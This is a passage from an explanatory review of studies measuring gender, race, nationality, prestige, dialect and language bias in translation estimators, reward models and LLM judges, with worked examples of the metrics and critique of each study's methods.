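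Estimators can also choose among a translation model's candidate outputs. Zaranis and colleagues had the translation model TowerInstruct generate 50 candidates per sentence and let an estimator pick one. They compared how often the output matched feminine and masculine references, with 0 for equal frequency and negative values for more masculine output. TowerInstruct scored −45.7 without an estimator, −46.8 with CometKiwi 22, and −43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL.

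These changes are small compared with the bias TowerInstruct already had. CometKiwi 23 XXL had the stronger masculine preference in the minimal pairs, yet it made the output slightly less masculine. The score gap on minimal pairs was therefore a poor guide to how an estimator would affect the gender of the output. An estimator's choice among 50 candidates depends on many differences besides gender, and some sets may contain no good feminine translation.

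#### A correction with gender-flipped translations

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, correct an estimator's score at the time of use. A language model finds words that involve gender and writes feminine, masculine and neutral versions of the translation. The estimator scores every version. If the source leaves gender open, the spread b between the highest and lowest scores serves as a measure of bias, and the system mixes in a score from the language model with weight

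w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

For instance, if the scores differ by 0.04, w is 0.2/1.2, so the language model contributes a sixth of the final score. If all versions score the same, the estimator's score is used unchanged. A similar rule applies when the source specifies a gender and the estimator scores the wrong form higher.

Across six languages, the correction raised CometKiwi 22's average ratio of feminine to masculine scores from 0.985 to 0.994, closing a little over half of the gap. It also raised the share of correct forms chosen in Hindi from 55% to 74%. Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones. The corrected scores agreed better with human ratings of English–German translations than the original scores did, but a prompted judge without any correction did even better on the overall measure.

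The language model's score alone was no fairer, with an average ratio of 0.983. Jang and colleagues report that giving this score a larger weight can make the scores favour feminine forms. The method is thus better understood as calibration than as removal of the underlying bias, and its fixed weight of 5 may not suit other estimators.

### Reward models and stereotypes that cancel out

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found stereotypes in reward models on BBQ and StereoSet, though the stereotypes varied from model to model. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots that were trained directly on preference data and so yield an implicit reward for any answer.

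For StereoSet, Ghazaryan and Dönmez presented the context sentence as the user's message and a continuation as the answer. In one item the context is "My professor is a Hispanic man". In the stereotypical continuation he came to the country illegally, and in the anti-stereotypical one he is a legal citizen. The test has 2,123 such pairs, with 976 on race, 827 on occupation, 242 on gender and 78 on religion.

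#### Directional log-odds

Reward models use different scales, so a gap of one point can be large for one model and trivial for another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead counted which continuation scored higher and calculated the *directional log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(share of pairs the anti-stereotype wins / share the stereotype wins)

Suppose a model prefers the anti-stereotype in 97 of the 242 gender pairs and the stereotype in 145. The log-odds are ln(97/145) = −0.40. Zero means an even split, and a negative value means the model favours stereotypes. The measure does not account for the strength of each preference, so a model with many slight preferences can look as biased as one with many strong ones.

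Pooling results across categories of stereotype can hide clear biases that run in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical reward model might prefer the anti-stereotype in 60% of the 976 race pairs (log-odds of about 0.41) and 40% of the 827 occupation pairs (about −0.41). Across all 1,803 pairs, it would prefer the anti-stereotype in about 916, or 51%, and the pooled log-odds would be only 0.03.

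Something similar happened in several of the five leading reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. The table gives their log-odds:

| Reward model | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −0.56 | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| INF-ORM-70B | −0.52 | −0.44 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
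| InternLM2-7B | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −0.58 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.21 |

Skywork-8B looks almost neutral overall, but it chose the stereotype in 64% of gender pairs and the anti-stereotype in 57% of race pairs. The religion results are the least certain, because they come from 78 pairs and only InternLM2-7B's preference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

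Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones. None significantly preferred anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred anti-stereotypes.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data counteract racial and religious stereotypes but do not address those about gender and occupation. This is plausible, but they neither varied the preference data nor measured the same stereotypes in the base models. There is indirect evidence from the 11 chatbots, whose implicit rewards were close to neutral on gender and occupation. An implicit reward normally measures how far preference training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. A value near zero suggests that training changed these stereotypes little, so a chatbot could still have them from its base model. If the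 same holds for the dedicated reward models, their gender stereotypes are more likely to come from their base models than from preference data. But the chatbots and the reward models had different base models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Avoiding stereotypes at the expense of context

A reward model could avoid stereotypes simply by giving low scores to any sentence about a social group. To check this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez also paired each stereotype with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The knee was bruised" after the context about the professor. Four of the five leading models preferred the stereotypical but relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs, and OffsetBias-8B, which its developers trained to resist scoring biases, did so in 69%. Across the 16 reward models, those with a stronger preference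 for anti-stereotypes tended to have a weaker preference for relevance (rank correlation 0.63).

Someone who used such a model to pick the best of several answers might get less stereotyped but also less relevant ones. But part of the effect may come from the unusual format. When the prompt asked for "one more sentence" to continue the text, InternLM2-7B strongly preferred relevant sentences, as the other four models did. Its overall log-odds on stereotypes also changed from 0.37 to −0.22, so it no longer appeared to avoid stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not repeat this check with OffsetBias-8B. The instruction had much less influence on the broader pattern, and preferences on gender, occupation and race kept their direction in all five models wherever they differed from zero.

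#### Winogender and the limits of a pronoun test

Gender bias on the Winogender sentences differed from that on StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the reward models 240 pairs of sentences, each with a "he" version and a "she" version to choose between. Skywork-8B preferred "he" in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B and InternLM2-7B preferred "she" in 65% and 60%. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference, although it had the strongest gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet.

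These results need not conflict, because preferences that follow occupational stereotypes can cancel out across occupations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared the number of occupations for which a model preferred each pronoun, but those numbers can also balance out. Detecting the stereotype would require checking whether the model's preferred pronoun for each occupation matches the stereotype.

The Winogender results are also fragile. An instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the models' choices and moved Skywork-8B's log-odds from −1.01 to −0.44. Rescoring identical sentences with a different batch size, a technical setting, changed 2% to 20% of choices, compared with at most 4.3% on StereoSet. Small pronoun preferences on Winogender are therefore hard to distinguish from numerical noise.

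#### Does a better reward model have less bias?

Of the 27 models, 24 had published scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Models that ranked higher on it tended to be better at recognising safe, moral and ethical answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the benchmark and average accuracy on three test sets. The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender (not statistically significant). On Winogender, the correlation with the log-odds was −0.09.

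Among the 13 dedicated reward models with published scores, the correlations rose to about 0.7 for race and religion but remained weak for gender, at 0.18. A high benchmark score is therefore little reason to expect that a reward model is free of gender stereotypes.

Even the correlations for race and religion may not reflect model quality. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each of the 24 models only with others from the same base-model family, both correlations disappeared. A model's family predicted stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark score did. We would expect this if reward models inherit part of their bias from their base models, but the families also differ in age and in the preference data their developers used.

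### Identity sentences that are not swaps

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports gender and race bias in 18 judges and reward models, measured with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers took pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one, and added an identity sentence, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the beginning of only the better answer. After another language model checked the altered pairs, 327 remained for gender and 297 for race.

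The measure is the share of initially correct choices that become wrong after the change. For gender, it ranged from 8.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 35.2% for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. For race, it ranged from 12.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55.0% for another Llama-based reward model.

The test does not compare "I am a woman" with "I am a man" in the same answer, so these figures do not measure a score gap between groups. An evaluator may mark an answer down because its opening is irrelevant, or because a chatbot is claiming to be a woman. The researchers also did not add a neutral sentence, such as "I am left-handed", for comparison. Some choices might change even if the evaluator is not sensitive to identity, especially when the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

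Sentences about race changed more correct choices than sentences about gender in 16 of the 18 evaluators. Since both are equally irrelevant, this weakly suggests that the content of the sentence matters. But the race and gender tests used different pairs of answers, so the gap could also come from differences in the pairs' difficulty. The sentences also describe the supposed author rather than a person in the text, so this test is more like those that vary the author's identity.

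The researchers retrained several evaluators to resist all the biases in the benchmark. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B originally changed 26.9% of its correct choices. After training with examples of the biases, it changed 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those examples. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B changed 9.3% of its correct choices with the new training and 31.2% with ordinary training.

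Those results show an overall improvement across all types of bias, but they give no separate figures for gender and race, where the training could have made an evaluator worse. The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers that contained the identity cues and left the correct answers unchanged. An evaluator could learn from this that an identity sentence is a sign of a bad answer. The benchmark puts the sentence in the better answer, so an evaluator that learned this would do worse on gender and race.

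### Test sentences and text that models write

Most of the items in these studies are templates or short sentences that people wrote for a test. Researchers can change one word at a time in such items, but the results are a limited guide to bias in practice. Reward models learn from full answers to users' requests, so a single sentence with no instruction is an unusual input for them, as the changes in InternLM2-7B's results illustrate. In a chatbot's story, a stereotype may also lie in the plot or in how characters behave, and swapping pronouns doesn't change either.

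The test items also do not come from the models under test. If a reward model gives a higher score to a stereotyped sentence from StereoSet, we do not know how often, if ever, its base model would write that sentence. The results can therefore show that a model is biased as an evaluator, but not how closely that bias resembles the same model's bias as a generator.

Two experiments used model-written text. In one, Zaranis and colleagues repeated part of their test with Google Translate's output, keeping only pairs in which both translations used the correct gender and were of similar quality. All seven trained metrics still made 1.17 to 1.96 times as many errors on feminine sources as on masculine ones. The masculine advantage thus extends beyond polished human translations, although this output came from a separate system, not the metrics' own language models.

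*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a Skywork reward model on a language model's answers to prompts written in white and Black versions or male and female versions. The reward model scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. It gave the same answer a higher reward under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male version in 73.8%.

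Rewards for different prompts need not share a zero point, so these percentages alone could reflect a constant shift between the two versions. A constant shift would affect all answers equally, but the effect differed between the two sets of answers. Scoring under the white version instead of the Black one raised rewards by 0.331 points for answers written for the white version and by only 0.153 points for answers written for the Black version.

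An answer receives a bonus of about 0.09 points, half of the difference, under the version of the prompt for which the model wrote it. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. The reward model therefore judges the answers differently depending on the group in the prompt. Determining whether it is rewarding useful tailoring or a stereotype would require comparing the answers themselves, not just their rewards.

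## Tests that change only the stated author

Other tests keep the text the same and change only what the model is told about the author, such as whether a manuscript comes from Harvard or a little-known college.

An early test of this kind was part of CALM, a framework for measuring twelve biases in judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave six judges 150 pairs of answers, with a note in the instructions saying that one answer came from, for example, a woman, a Black person or a refugee. They counted how often each judge kept its original choice. Judges sometimes change their choice for no reason, so the researchers also repeated comparisons without the note. ChatGPT kept its choice 68% of the time with the note and 91% without it. The note made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the drop for the other three judges was 8 to 11 percentage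 points.

The test did not record whether choices moved towards or away from the labelled author. The notes, like the identity sentences in JudgeBiasBench, had no contrasting label, such as "man". But CALM has a separate test of irrelevant personal remarks, such as that an answer's author loves pasta. Four of the six judges changed their choices more often after these remarks than after the notes about identity.

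### Nationality and political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test with labels that can be compared. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, setting out the position it considered right. The topics ranged from lockdowns and climate policy to Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten source conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The conditions were: no source; "a person"; a person from China; a person from France; a person from the US; an unnamed language model; and each of the four models by name.

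Without a stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek's, where it fell by 6.2 percentage points. On the three geopolitical topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek's model, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

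The models did not simply favour their country of origin. DeepSeek's model was the harshest on Chinese authors, and Grok 2, an American model, could be just as harsh on Americans. Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

The models' explanations suggest a different mechanism. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale infer that the models assume people share their government's position and then rate the statement against that position. Some of the exceptions fit this account. On Gaza, DeepSeek's model agreed slightly more with statements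 attributed to Chinese people, and on environmental topics the Chinese label had no visible effect.

The finding does not rule out every national leaning, because a model could favour the Chinese government's views without favouring Chinese people. DeepSeek's model gave one pro-independence statement 50% agreement with no source, but 0% when the prompt attributed it to "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China", citing the One-China policy. A mention of China may therefore lead the model to apply the official position, whoever the author is. Statements defending Beijing's positions would make a good test. If the models rate statements by how well they match an expected view, a Chinese label should raise agreement with these statements, whereas a general prejudice against Chinese authors should lower it.

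These ratings also measure agreement, not quality. A judge grading the same statements for clarity might react much less to the label.

### Age, education and unacknowledged cues

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After the two texts, the prompt gave a label for each. The labels fell into six families, covering the kind of source (such as human or language model), the date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

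Their tables show how much swapping the labels changed the judge's choices. If a judge picks the first story in 70% of pairs when its author is labelled "educated" and the other "uneducated", and in 24% of pairs when the labels are reversed, the shift is 46 percentage points. The table gives the shifts for four of the six judges on the stories. A positive shift means the judge favoured the educated, older, male or Black author.

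| Judge | Education | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 |

Qwen3 235B had the largest education shift, at 74 points. Gender shifts ranged from about −6 to 4 points for all six judges on both kinds of text. With 100 pairs, a shift of 6 points is a net change of six choices, which could easily be chance. Opposite preferences on different texts could also cancel out in this measure.

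The judges also gave a short reason for each choice, and Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often these reasons mentioned the label. On the stories, no judge mentioned age. Claude 3 Haiku mentioned education in only 1.5% of its reasons, although the education label shifted its choices by 65 points. Leaving out the label is less of a concern for GPT-4o, because most of its choices did not depend on it.

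Qwen3 showed the opposite mismatch on the factual questions. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who read only the judges' explanations would miss the effect of age and suspect an ethnic bias that hardly appears in the choices. The output format may contribute to this, since it asks for the choice first and the judge then explains an answer it has already given.

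### Institution and gender in peer review

Peer review is a natural setting for these tests because reviewers at many journals see who wrote a paper. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each prompt named one author and one institution. The researchers compared each paper's ratings under eight highly ranked institutions with its ratings under eight lower-ranked ones.

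All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, although most comparisons ended in a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. On papers the conference had accepted, it gave the higher rating to the highly ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. Models also tended to give higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 publications at top venues than to authors with none.

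Gender effects were smaller and went in both directions. For accepted papers with an MIT affiliation, Gemini favoured men's names by 14.7% to 12.5%, while GPT-4o Mini favoured women's names by 10.0% to 7.8%.

The institutional gap may be partly a reaction to nationality. Four of the eight lower-ranked universities are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which have no universities in the highly ranked group, and the authors' names matched their universities' countries. One of Gemini's reviews contained the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

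Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, paired a more prestigious university with a less prestigious one in the same US state: Harvard with Bridgewater State, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. They combined each university with 40 names that signal gender and ethnicity, and collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. The less prestigious affiliation lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. That affiliation also raised the share of reviews that recommended rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. The average effects of gender and race on the scores were at most 0.3%.

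The effect of the stated author's gender depended on the university's prestige. Compared with men at the same kind of university, women's rate of rejection recommendations was 1.6 percentage points higher at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones. This result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Labels might change more decisions on borderline papers.

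Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of affiliation in two open models that reviewed 165 ICLR papers. On a ten-point scale, their average scores were 0.06 and 0.05 points higher with a prestigious affiliation than with an obscure one. That is about 0.7% to 0.8% of the average score, similar to the gap in Howell and colleagues' audit, which had enough responses to detect a gap that small. Alharbi's obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations.

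Alharbi's reviewers were also poor at telling papers apart. Without author labels or figures, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for groups of papers whose average human ratings ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Any label can have little effect on an evaluator that gives nearly every paper a 7.

### Preferences in the probabilities behind a rating

A whole-number rating can hide a small preference. Before a model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each number it could write, and under the usual deterministic setting it writes the most probable one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this the *hard rating*. They also computed a *soft rating* for the seven open models. The model first writes its comments on the paper. The researchers then read the probability of each rating from 1 to 10 at the point where the number would appear, multiply each rating by its probability and add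 the results:

soft rating = Σ r · P(r)

Suppose that, for a paper from MIT, a model gives the ratings 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The soft rating is

5 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.60 + 7 × 0.30 = 6.20

When the same paper is attributed to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, and the soft rating is 5.90. The hard rating is 6 for both versions, so the final output looks neutral. If the system instead sampled its ratings from these probabilities, the MIT version would receive a 7 twice as often.

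When Ministral 8B, a small open model, rated accepted papers, highly ranked institutions won 4.3% of comparisons with hard ratings and 68.6% with soft ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training hides a preference the model still has internally.

The jump from 4.3% to 68.6% makes the hidden preference look larger than it is. Soft ratings have two decimal places and rarely tie, so the share of ties fell from 94.2% to 4.8%. Among the comparisons that had a winner, the highly ranked institution won 74% with hard ratings and 72% with soft ones. The preference was therefore just as one-sided with hard ratings, but it appeared in far fewer comparisons. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the preference, because a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of a whole point.

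Rounding alone could produce this pattern in a model that was never trained against bias. To show that later training masks the preference, researchers would have to compare the same model's soft ratings before and after that training.

### Filenames and recent models

Most of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) ran a preregistered test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov wrote four documents and had each model rate the writing in each from 0 to 10 under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". Repeating each combination 152 times gave 10,944 ratings.

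On average, Claude and Gemini scored texts 0.05 points lower under the name Chen than under the name Sergey, while GPT scored them the same. Compared with a neutral filename or Sergey's, filenames that credited a chatbot lowered the average score by 0.09 points in GPT and 0.20 in Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 in Claude.

The effects on single documents were often much larger. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less for a book excerpt, and these differences nearly cancelled in the average. In a second experiment with 90 model-written texts, label effects that were consistent across texts accounted for about 63% of the variation due to labels in GPT and Gemini but only 18% in Claude, so a test that reports only the average for each label would miss most of the labels' effect on Claude's scores. Popov compared only one Chinese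 name with one Russian name in the first experiment, so the differences may reflect these two names rather than ethnicity.

Popov's average gap of 0.05 on a ten-point scale is far smaller than the drop of 24 points out of 100 that Germani and Spitale measured. This difference is not good evidence that newer models have lost the earlier bias, because Popov's models rated the writing in documents on subjects such as chess, and a surname is a weaker signal than a stated nationality.

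Popov found no consistent preference for filenames that named the judge's own model family. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave scores 0.29 to 0.57 points higher to texts labeled as their own, whether or not they had written them. Self-preference can thus come from a label as well as from the style of the text.

### Could the label be a reasonable cue?

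The studies use different units, so effect sizes are easiest to compare within a study. In Marioriyad and colleagues' test, education affected most judges' choices more than age did, and both usually mattered more than gender or ethnicity. In the peer-review audits, institution mattered more than gender. Models thus tend to react most to labels that many people would accept as signs of competence.

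Some of those labels can be informative. A reviewer cannot check from the manuscript whether the researchers collected their data carefully, and an institution's resources or an author's record may be evidence of that. Education may likewise help predict whether a factual answer is correct when the judge cannot verify it. Education is much harder to defend as a cue to the quality of a short story, since the judge has the whole text. Yet label effects were on average larger for stories than for factual answers (23 points against 18 across all label families). When it is less clear which text is better, a judge may rely more on whatever else the prompt contains.

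An author's age is at best a weak cue for judging a text, and gender and ethnicity seem to add nothing. Nationality may suggest that an author knows a country first-hand, but it does not affect whether a statement about Taiwan is right.

Howell and colleagues argue that prestige cannot be a legitimate cue in their audit, because the manuscript is identical under every affiliation. This argument is not conclusive, because the model isn't told that the affiliations were assigned at random, and outside the experiment an affiliation may predict flaws that the text does not reveal. The argument is stronger when the task is to score the manuscript itself, because a reviewer who marks down a sound paper on the grounds that similar institutions tend to produce weaker ones is judging the institution rather than the paper.

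A model may have gender associations even if its scores show only small gender effects. GPT-4o-mini gave papers by men and women nearly the same scores. Howell and colleagues also had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, a wider gap than the actual US figures of 53.7% and 40.8%. These results are consistent with partial inheritance, in which a stereotype affects writing but has little effect on scoring. But the two tasks used different models, and a model writing a CV has to guess at the person's career, whereas a model scoring a paper can use the manuscript as evidence.

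### Removing the label

Developers can remove bias that depends on an author label by simply withholding the label from the evaluator. The evaluator's input is then the same whichever author the label names, so its expected scores are also the same, and it passes the invariance test without retraining. Howell and colleagues point out that withholding the label is easier to enforce for a model than for a human reviewer, because the model sees only the text it receives. Popov's results suggest that developers should also scramble filenames and other metadata.

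The alternative is to keep the label and tell the judge to ignore it, as Ye and colleagues recommend. Howell and colleagues consider this less reliable, citing studies in which fairness instructions reduced bias only superficially or inconsistently. Advice published by the Informationsdienst Wissenschaft alongside Germani and Spitale's study suggests running an evaluation with and without the source, which at least shows whether the label changes the result.

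Every author has to be anonymous for the comparison to be fair. In Howell and colleagues' audit, naming any author lowered the share of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, so a system that hid some names and showed others would favour the named authors.

A text can also reveal its author without a label. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising them. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that models can narrow down the likely author from five candidates using only a title and abstract, even for papers published after the models were trained. A model that can guess an author when asked may not do so while scoring, but hiding the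 name cannot rule it out.

Removing the author's name does not remove bias that the text itself triggers. If a judge prefers stories about male surgeons, the surgeon's gender is still in the story. If it gives lower scores to African-American English, the dialect is still in the text. A developer could rewrite the answer in Standard American English before scoring it, but the judge would then be grading a different text from the original.

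## Tests that change the dialect or language

Changing the dialect or language of a text means rewriting it, so these tests are only as good as the conversion.

### Reward models and African-American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared how reward models score African-American English and standard American English. They started with RewardBench, where each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They removed items with computer code, which left 1,843, mostly in standard English. They then used twenty rules to convert every prompt and answer into African-American English. Ten rules change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is" and the possessive "'s", which turns "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The other ten change the spelling to reflect pronunciation, as in "respeck" for "respect".

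The test covered 12 dedicated reward models and five chatbots that yield an implicit reward. All 17 were worse at picking the better answer when the prompt and both answers were in dialect. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the question about the PIN was in standard English, but scored "1234" higher in the dialect version.

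Mire and colleagues tested separately which variety the models prefer, because accuracy is measured on pairs of answers in the same variety and so cannot show a preference between varieties. They kept the prompt in dialect and scored each answer in both dialect and standard English. All 17 models gave the standard English versions higher scores on average, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. For most models, this preference was only slightly stronger when the prompt was in standard English, so they barely reward an answer for matching the user's dialect.

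That preference may suit some users. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers of African-American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because people who write in dialect have no reason to want worse answers.

The preference for standard English was far less uniform on text that people had written. The 2,365 pairs were mostly dialect tweets with standard versions by human translators. Six models preferred the standard versions, nine preferred the dialect and two had no clear preference. The three models that preferred dialect most strongly were chatbots with implicit rewards. However, the pairs had no prompts, so the models scored each text as a reply to an empty message, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

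Mire and colleagues also looked for dialect in the models' preference data. They used a classifier, built from tweets and US census data, that estimates how closely a text resembles African-American English. For the 13 models with public preference data, average estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.08. The original RewardBench answers scored 0.06 and the human-written dialect texts 0.39. The preference data seem to contain very little dialect, which could explain part of the loss of accuracy. But the averages vary too little across models to show whether a model trained on more dialect would do better.

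### Questions in dialect with the same answer

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten other reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem has a version in standard English and one in African-American English, and Yang paired both with the same correct answer. Five models gave significantly higher average scores with the standard version and three with the dialect version, while the other two showed no significant difference. Across all ten models, scores were higher with the standard version for algorithm problems and with the dialect version for logic and planning problems, but did not differ significantly for maths. None of these gaps exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation.

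Two reward models from Ai2, a research institute, showed opposite biases although both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base model scored answers to questions in standard English 0.41 points higher, while the one built on a version further trained to follow instructions scored them 0.19 points lower. Instruction tuning may have reversed the gap here, but it does not always do so, since Ai2's reward model built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored answers to standard English questions slightly higher.

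Yang also scored single tokens, with a method from research on the values that reward models inherit from their base models. The prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word or part of a word, and each token served as the whole answer. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". But the tokens also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect, so the gap may be weak evidence about dialect itself.

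### Why the two studies differ

The dialect appears in a different part of the input in each test, as the table shows. The last three columns count reward models.

| Test | What changes | Favour standard | Favour dialect | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, dialect prompt | Rule-converted answer | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, no prompt | Human-written text | 6 | 9 | 2 |
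| Yang, fixed answer | Question | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Yang, fixed prompt | Single token, five dialects pooled | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A reward model can prefer answers in standard English without scoring every answer lower when the question is in dialect. Yang's results are therefore evidence against a general penalty for dialect, but they do not show whether the preference for standard English answers that Mire and colleagues found is real.

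Yang's question test is also harder to interpret, because rewards for different prompts may not share a zero point. A gap of 0.4 points could be a constant shift that doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

The two studies have no reward models in common, and Yang's are mostly newer. They also used different tasks, since RewardBench includes chat and safety prompts and Yang used only reasoning problems. Either difference could explain part of the disagreement. A better comparison would run both sets of models on answers that speakers of the dialect wrote to real prompts.

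### The same answers in 23 languages

Evaluators can give higher scores to text in languages with less text available for training. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four judges and four reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The judges' average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models gave their lowest average score to English and their highest to Greek. The smaller a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the higher its rewards tended to be (rank correlation −0.81). Two further judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern.

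"Lower-resource" is relative here, because the researchers class all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource. The results may not extend to languages with very little training data, such as Yoruba.

Higher scores often don't benefit speakers of smaller languages. If a safety filter is more lenient in Hindi, harmful answers are more likely to reach Hindi speakers. In a contest between essays in different languages, the same leniency would put people who write in English at a disadvantage. In both cases the score depends on something other than the content, which violates the invariance condition regardless of which group benefits.

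The usual accuracy test misses this problem because it compares answers within one language. Suppose an evaluator's score for answer x in language ℓ is

s(x, ℓ) = q(x) + b(ℓ)

where q is the quality of the answer and b is a bonus for the language. The bonus cancels when both answers are in the same language. For example, a judge might give a good and a bad answer 3.6 and 3.0 in English, and 4.1 and 3.5 in Hindi. It ranks both pairs correctly, but with a pass mark of 3.3 the bad answer passes only in Hindi.

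Reward models' scores can differ greatly between languages. For each reward model and type of task, Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one cut-off score across languages that half of the answers would pass. Pass rates in the most leniently and most strictly scored languages differed by 33 percentage points on average. On safety prompts, one Skywork model ranked pairs of answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

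Subtracting each language's average bonus reduced the gap in pass rates from 33 to 12 points. This correction works only if the language of each text is identified correctly. When Hindi content appeared inside an English frame, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, 75% of the mixed texts passed instead of the intended 50%.

### Generous or less discerning?

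Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answer in each pair, because the scores of the better answers bunch together near the top. Their result could also occur if the evaluator overlooks mistakes in Hindi, which would raise the scores of bad Hindi answers but not good ones. For example, it might give a good and a bad answer 4 and 2 in English, but 3.5 and 2.5 in Hindi. A test of only bad answers would miss the half point that the good answer loses.

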